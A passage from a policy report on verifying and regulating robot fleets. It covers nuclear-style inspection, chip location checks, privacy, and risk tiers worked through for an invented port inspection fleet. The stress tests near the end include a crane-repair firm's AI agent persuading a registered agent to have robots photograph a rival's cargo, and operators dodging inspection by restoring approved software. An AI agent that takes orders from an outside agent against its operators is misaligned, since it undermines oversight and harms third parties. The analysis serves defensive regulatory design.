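The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same formula to decide how many containers of nuclear material to measure. It can choose *d* more easily because it has set the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb, for example 8 kilograms of plutonium. If a store holds 100 cans with 2 kilograms in each, a thief would need four. To keep the risk of missing all four at 10 percent, inspectors would have to measure 44 cans. Robots have no equivalent threshold, because the number that matters could be one in a crowd or hundreds on a road network.

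| | Nuclear inspection | Chemical inspection | Robot fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Quantities of listed chemicals, and the plants that handle them | Machines, software versions and permissions |
| Access | Declared sites; under an additional agreement also other places, usually with 24 hours' notice | Routine visits to declared plants; a special inspection anywhere in a member state, with at least 12 hours' notice | Whatever the licence or law provides |
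| Evidence after cheating | Missing material, broken seals, particles on surfaces | Missing chemicals, residues in equipment and soil | Often none once someone restores the approved software |

Nuclear inspectors can check for missing material by adding what entered a plant to what was there before, then subtracting what left and what remains. Any unexplained difference larger than measurement error needs investigation. Inspectors can't do this for software, because copying a program doesn't reduce the original and nobody can say how many copies there should be.

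A robot looks the same whichever program it runs. If it stores two versions, it can switch between them in the time it takes to restart, or within seconds if the change affects only one part of the program. Twelve hours' notice of an inspection might be too short to clean a chemical plant, but an operator could restore the licensed software on 10,000 robots over a network in less time than that.

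Attestation reduces this advantage because the authority can ask for a report at any moment without sending anyone. Reports from current TPM security chips also include a count of restarts. If two reports list approved software but the count has gone up, the robot may have run other software in between. Inspectors would then have a reason to ask about the restarts, although robots also restart for innocent reasons. Inspectors also can't tell from the count whether someone has connected the motors to a different computer.

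Older inspection systems also struggled to find things nobody had declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same complex. Its discovery led to an additional agreement giving inspectors wider access. The chemical weapons treaty lets any member request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in its first 25 years, partly because an accusation has political consequences. A city could search a warehouse more easily because it can ask a court for a warrant, but it would still need a reason to suspect that warehouse.

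### Checking where AI chips are

Some proposals for verifying AI agreements would put more of the checking into hardware. The most developed idea is a location check for the chips in data centres, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). As in attestation, the chip uses a secret key to sign a random number from a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes *t* seconds puts an upper limit on the chip's distance:

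*distance ≤ c × t ÷ 2,*

where *c* is the speed of light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, it is within 600 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow a reply but can't make it faster, unless he extracts the key and gives it to a computer near the server.

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips for export. That December, NVIDIA said it had built software that could help customers locate their chips, but installation would be optional. Location checking is therefore close to use for honest customers. To be reliable against smugglers, the check must be compulsory and the chip's key must withstand an attack by someone who has the chip in a laboratory.

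Methods for checking what the chips do are much less advanced. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues set out six ways to verify rules on large-scale AI development and use. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, including whistleblowers. They concluded that governments could eventually combine several of these so that the whole system wouldn't fail if one did, but many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested. The methods that rely on people need less new engineering but depend on employees being willing to speak up.

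Baker and colleagues considered systems with thousands of advanced chips. Robot models need far fewer, so training or running one might fall below the threshold of such an agreement. The delay check is also imprecise for robots on a mobile network. If the connection adds 30 milliseconds, the check can locate the robot only to within about 4,500 kilometres. A robot can report a much more precise position from satellite navigation, but an attacker with a transmitter can fake the signals.

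These checks would be more useful for a large planner that runs in a data centre and directs robots in many cities. They could help the authority establish where the planner's computers are and, if the monitoring devices work, which model they run, but the authority would still have to inspect the robots.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Every method described so far gives the authority information that someone has good reason to protect. Remote ID reveals a drone pilot's position to strangers as well as police. A delivery company's routes reveal its customers, and a hospital robot's video shows patients. The software that coordinates a fleet may be the most valuable thing its maker owns.

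American courts have so far accepted Remote ID. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected drone-racing business owner Tyler Brennan's claim that the rule allowed unconstitutional searches. The judges reasoned that people who fly drones in the open have little expectation of privacy about their location during the flight. That argument is much weaker for a robot in somebody's bedroom. The ruling also left room for later challenges to how officials use the data.

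Companies reporting driverless-car crashes to NHTSA could ask the agency to withhold three items from the public: the software version, whether the car was operating where its maker intended, and the description of the crash. NHTSA saw all three, but outside researchers lacked much of what they would need to compare crashes or spot a pattern the agency had missed.

The chemical weapons treaty deals with secrets through managed access. During a special inspection, a state may cover sensitive equipment, have inspectors choose a random selection of rooms, and limit laboratory tests to whether a listed chemical is present. It may also log off its computers. That last protection would defeat a robot inspection, because the evidence is mainly on the computers. Other remedies would protect part of the information:

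- **Changing identifiers.** A drone could broadcast a new code for each flight, which only the authority could match to the owner. This would stop strangers from following a pilot from day to day, but not from walking up to them during a flight. GAO described such codes in 2024 as something operators might be able to choose in future.
- **Answers instead of data.** A company could keep its routes and answer questions such as "Was any of your robots within 100 metres of this address at 15:10?" Without a tamper-evident log, it could simply lie.
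- **Less exact positions.** For routine monitoring, a robot could report its district instead of its street. The authority could then count robots in an area but not catch one in front of a school.
- **Inspection at the company's premises.** Officials could test software on the maker's own computers and take away only the results. The maker would have to let them choose the tests and confirm that the same version runs on the street.

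Home robots should routinely send the authority very little, perhaps their serial number, software version and signs of tampering. A heavy robot in public should also send its position, because people on the pavement have not agreed to the risk and the street offers little privacy. After a serious injury, investigators should be able to get the full recording from either kind of robot. The law should limit how long they may keep it and whom they may show it to, or an accident would become an easy way to obtain months of video from someone's home.

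## Tiers by capability and setting, worked through for one fleet

AI companies' access tiers mostly sort customers by trust. Tiers for robots must also account for the machine and where it works, and the proposals published since 2025 differ on which of these factors to rank. For example, if a home robot sends the authority only its software version while a heavy street robot also sends its position, the two are already in different tiers.

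### RAND's port attack and its pyramid

Vermeer and colleagues start from a worst case in which an attacker with very advanced AI hijacks robots, driverless vehicles and drones around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. The attacker uses them to carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks there. Hijacked vehicles block the motorways to keep emergency crews out, and hijacked locomotives block the railway. The attack endangers a million people who live or work in the area and disrupts a third of American container shipping capacity.

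The scenario has no probability attached and leaves out how the attacker gets the explosives, which may be the step where police have the best chance of catching him. But the hijacked machines are there lawfully, so regulators could require their owners and manufacturers to make them harder to hijack.

The paper arranges the remedies as a pyramid. The base is safe design, such as making a robot move out of the way when it breaks down. The next layer is security against tampering and hacking, and the top is law, including liability, mandatory standards and bans.

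Vermeer and colleagues would base legal restrictions on both a robot's capability and its setting. They would allow a vacuuming robot in most homes and offices with few rules, impose more rules on military bases, and ban it from the Oval Office, where the risk of spying far outweighs the labour saved. They would ban armed, generally capable robots from all civilian use.

The proposal is also based on a principle from computer security: a robot should have only the functions its task requires, and anyone who adds a capability should have to justify it. This is its most useful part, because a robot without an arm can't place a bomb, no matter who controls it.

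The proposal has no numerical thresholds, so an official couldn't use it to classify a particular robot. One suggested rule would ban artificial general intelligence from robot controllers, but the paper gives no test for distinguishing it from a narrower system. Vermeer and colleagues admit that few, if any, restrictions are free of economic cost, since the capabilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful.

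### Ranking the body, the software or the job

Perlo and colleagues want robots to pass safety tests and get a certificate before public use. The maker would publish how it trained the robot, how the robot performed in tests and where it is meant to be used. Governments could then make it illegal to use the robot anywhere else. A driverless limousine would face harder tests than a toy, but the paper leaves the exact categories to technical experts. It also leaves open whether a national laboratory or private firms should do the testing.

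For liability, they suggest naming the responsible party in advance, as Britain does for self-driving cars. Legislators would also decide when the maker is at fault, such as when it fails to send out a safety update. Any tier scheme needs rules like these, because a tier determines how much care a robot requires but not who must provide it.

The law must also define which robots need a certificate. Alden and Michael (2026), in *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, show how definitions based on body shape go wrong. One American bill covers robots that resemble "a human silhouette", which leaves courts to decide about two-armed robots on wheels. Another covers robots that walk on two or four limbs, so a six-legged robot would escape it. Alden and Michael's advice is to "regulate autonomy, not anatomy". Their employer's classification, Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification*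 (2026), has three levels of autonomy:

- Non-autonomous: a person determines the robot's movements, in advance or by remote control.
- Low autonomy: a person specifies the possible sequences of actions, and the software adapts the movements.
- High autonomy: the software works out its own sequence of actions, for example when someone tells it to load a dishwasher.

The autonomy level depends on the software, so an update can change it overnight. This makes autonomy a better basis for regulation than the number of legs, but it isn't enough by itself, because a robot that an attacker steers by remote control would be in the lowest level even if it carried explosives. Regulators therefore also have to consider the body, the classification's other axis, when licensing a robot.

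In *Legislating the Future for Physical AI in Agile Manufacturing*, Liang and Li's 2026 framework for factories ranks behaviour, with high-risk actions in Tier 1, uncertain or medium-risk behaviour in Tier 2 and harmless general advice in Tier 3. It divides duties among the model's provider, the firm that integrates the model, the factory and the operator, according to what each controls. That division would suit robot fleets well, but the tiers are less suitable because Tier 1 also includes leaks of secret designs, which call for different safeguards from a robot arm that might hit someone.

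In *ARC*, the newest proposal, Eide and Holt (2026) rank the job and argue that being able to do a task doesn't give a robot permission to do it. They would test the AI model, have an independent body certify the whole robot, and then issue a grant for one robot to do one kind of task at one site. For a robot that works near people in a care home, the grant would start as provisional and could count as earned only after at least 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. Even then, it would depend on continued good results. A near miss would suspend it automatically.

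This continuing check is the proposal's main advantage over a certificate issued once. MLex (2026) reports support for continuous testing at an AI summit in Singapore. But the proposal is a preprint from Wybe Labs that has not been peer reviewed, and it recommends certification and grant schemes that Wybe Labs wrote. Its main evidence about AI models is also ageing. It comes from a Google DeepMind test of leading models from 2025, all of which broke safety limits for a particular robot body at least 30 percent of the time.

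### The case for lighter rules

Robots for America, an industry coalition, wants the federal government to streamline permits and approvals so that factories adopt robots faster. Chairman Jay Obernolte told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that robots could ease labour shortages and protect workers' health by taking on the hardest physical tasks (*Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte at Robots Made in America*). If so, slow permits also put workers at risk, because a person has to keep climbing the fuel tanks while a port waits for permission to use an inspection robot.

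Existing rules have also allowed a lot of useful work. Eide and Holt cite a company's claim of more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries, although that figure doesn't show how many went wrong.

Perlo and colleagues accept that good policy doesn't always mean more regulation, because makers might compete on safety as Apple does on privacy. But they also warn that competition can push companies to release products too early. Market pressure works best when the customer suffers the harm. A port will stop buying robots that fall into the water, but it has less reason to pay for protection against a rare attack that would mostly hurt its neighbours. Light rules therefore make sense for most robots, and a tier scheme should require no permit for the lowest tier.

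### An invented fleet at three ports

This example fleet and its rules are invented. An inspection company uses 400 four-legged robots to look for leaks, hot cables and broken fences. It has 180 at a container port, 140 at an oil terminal and 80 at a ferry port. Each robot weighs 60 kilograms, climbs stairs and can carry 20 kilograms. A second company supplies the fleet software and runs 20 AI agents that assign the work, using a model it rents from an AI supplier. Either company can stop or redirect all 400 robots.

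The authority rates five factors from 1 to 3:

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | This fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Fixed, or rolls on flat floors | Rolls over rough ground | Climbs stairs or flies | 3 |
| Force, judged by weight with load | Under 10 kg | 10 to 100 kg | Over 100 kg | 2 |
| Autonomy | A person determines the movements | Software adapts preset actions | Software plans its own actions | 3 |
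| Robots that one agent, account or update can direct | Up to 10 | 11 to 100 | Over 100 | 3 |
| Site | Few people, nothing hazardous | Workers or some hazardous goods | Crowds or large fuel stores | 2 at the container port, 3 at the others |

A robot goes into the top tier if its site and at least two other factors rate 3. Other robots with a 3 on any factor go into the middle tier, and the rest need no permit. The robots at the container port are therefore in the middle tier, and identical robots at the oil terminal and ferry port are in the top tier.

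A low rating could offset a dangerously high one if the ratings were averaged, though averaging would be simpler. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives physical agents an average of only 1.92, although they score 3 for autonomy, authority to act, the reach of possible harm and irreversibility. It still puts them in its high-risk tier, but that tier includes everything from surgical robots to industrial automation, so it wouldn't help an official distinguish between the three ports.

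All the robots get the same updates, so their software can't differ by port even though the tiers can. The rules for updates and for the 20 agents should therefore match the strictest port's tier. Eide and Holt's grants wouldn't address this problem, since each covers one robot at one site, whatever the size of the fleet.

The authority also asks the company to justify each capability. Suppose the company wants arms on 40 robots at the oil terminal to open inspection hatches. If only six hatches need opening each day, the authority might allow two arms. It could also refuse powerful onboard computers. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that only motion control strictly has to run on the robot, while planning could run in the cloud. But a robot with a weak computer has to stop when it loses its connection.

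#### Who holds the permit

The inspection company holds the operating permit because its staff are at the ports. The software company needs a separate approval, since it can also command the whole fleet.

| Party | Permission | Main conditions | Evidence owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection company | Operating permit | A named person in charge at each port; a limit of 1.5 metres per second; fixed working areas; staff approval before a robot carries anything or leaves its area | Register of robots, positions, log of orders, incident reports |
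| Software company | Approval to direct the fleet | Orders only from 20 registered agents and named staff; gradual updates; an older version ready to restore | Tests of each update, attestation reports |
| AI supplier | No robot permit | Notice before it changes or withdraws the model | Record of the model versions the agents used |

Each robot also stops after a minute without fresh permission, so at its top permitted speed it could travel at most about 90 metres before stopping. The approval rule resembles advice in Singapore's framework for AI agents, which Shariff says recommends human approval for agents that control devices. The two companies are jointly and severally liable if a robot injures someone.

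#### How much evidence is enough

If the authority used Eide and Holt's thresholds, a separate grant for each robot would take 400 × 400 = 160,000 supervised hours. That would be about 94 years of work for one person watching one robot at a time, 1,700 hours a year.

The results would still be weak evidence. In 400 hours, the limit allows one intervention. If interventions happen independently, a robot that needs help twice as often as the limit allows has a 41 percent chance of passing.

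Because the robots share software, the authority could instead test ten at each port for 400 hours each and combine the results. The limit would then be ten interventions per port, and a group that needed help twice as often as allowed would have about a 1 percent chance of passing. The trials would take 12,000 hours instead of 160,000. Each of the other robots would still need a short mechanical check, because a shared test can't detect faults in individual robots, such as a worn knee.

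Automatic suspension after a near miss also needs changing, because it gives staff a reason not to report one. The permit could let the company keep working after a near miss that it reports promptly and investigates, but require suspension if inspectors find one it hid.

For physical inspections, the authority decides that it wants a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered robot if there are 20. The sampling formula for licensed fleets gives

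*n = 400 × (1 − 0.05^(1/20)) ≈ 56.*

At an hour each, 56 inspections take one person seven working days. If five altered robots would be dangerous enough to worry about, about 181 inspections are needed, and if a single one would be, 380 are. Inspecting all 400 would take 50 working days, which is reasonable once a year for a fleet at an oil terminal.

This makes RAND's worry about the scale of inspection less serious for lasting changes to many robots. Inspecting each of 1,000 such fleets 56 times a year would take only about 33 full-time inspectors, not counting travel.

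### Four tests of the scheme

#### A faulty update

The scheme will probably detect a common fault before it reaches most of the robots, but it may miss a rare one. Suppose an update makes robots misjudge wet steel and fall. The permit requires the software company to try each update on 20 robots for a week, which gives 1,400 robot-hours if they work ten hours a day. A fault that appears once every 500 robot-hours has a 94 percent chance of appearing during the trial, but one that appears every 10,000 robot-hours has only a 13 percent chance. The trial should include robots at all three ports, because the container port may have no wet ferry ramps.

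If the fault appears after the full release, the company has to restore the old version. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for physical AI safety, warn that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require people to visit many sites. Permanent network connections can reduce those visits but add security and privacy risks. Recovery is easy at three staffed ports, though someone still has to lift a fallen robot off a fuel pipe. Gradual release provides most of the protection here, and restoring the older version limits how long the fault lasts.

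#### An agent from an unlicensed partner

The software company's agents sometimes ask a crane-repair firm's agent which cranes to inspect. The repair firm isn't approved to direct robots. The robots accept orders only from registered agents and named staff, so they would reject any order the repair firm's agent sent them directly.

The scheme is weaker if the repair firm's agent persuades a registered agent to give the order. The staff approval rule could stop an order to send eight robots out of their permitted area, if staff read the request properly. But the repair firm's agent might only ask for close-up photographs of a rival's cargo. The robots photograph containers every day, so this order breaks no limit and needs no approval. Nobody would notice it unless someone later checked the log and asked why the robots took the photographs.

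#### Robots resold abroad

The scheme delays a secret resale and will probably detect a large one. The permit requires the inspection company to register a buyer before a robot leaves the port, and the software company to cancel the robot's keys. Suppose the inspection company ignores this rule and ships 60 robots to a foreign dealer. The robots stop sending telemetry, which should raise questions within a day. Even if someone fakes the data, inspectors who ask to see 56 robots chosen at random are almost certain to pick at least one of the missing ones. If only five are missing, the chance of picking at least one is about 53 percent.

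Export law may add another check. If the ports were in China, the seller would need an export licence for any robot that met one of the new thresholds for legged robots.

A permanent identifier would help police trace a robot that turns up later. China's industry ministry has proposed a unique, tamper-proof identifier for every humanoid, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The proposal would also require all data to be erased when a humanoid is scrapped, but it doesn't cover four-legged robots. In this case the register is the main safeguard, and it works only until the robots leave the country. After that, cancelling the keys cuts the new owner off from the fleet software, but the owner still has a working robot and can install other software.

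#### A hostile buyer with an open model

The scheme mostly doesn't reach this buyer. He buys six second-hand robots, removes their radios and installs an open model that runs without a network connection. He never applies for a permit, so he doesn't have to submit evidence and inspectors don't have his address. He sends the AI supplier no requests that it could refuse. The one-minute stop doesn't help either, because he has replaced the software that enforces it.

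Two conditions might delay him. If every seller, including second-hand sellers, had to check for a permit before selling this kind of robot, he would need a false identity or a dishonest dealer. The law would have to define these robots by what their hardware can do, or dealers could avoid the check by selling them without software. The Foundation for American Innovation includes this kind of definition as an option in its advice to legislators. The limit on onboard computing would also force him to add a computer, which would take some skill, though the computer would fit within the 20-kilogram load.

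Neither condition would stop a patient buyer. If he sends the robots to the oil terminal, the port has to rely on its fences, its guards, and someone noticing six robots that aren't on the register.
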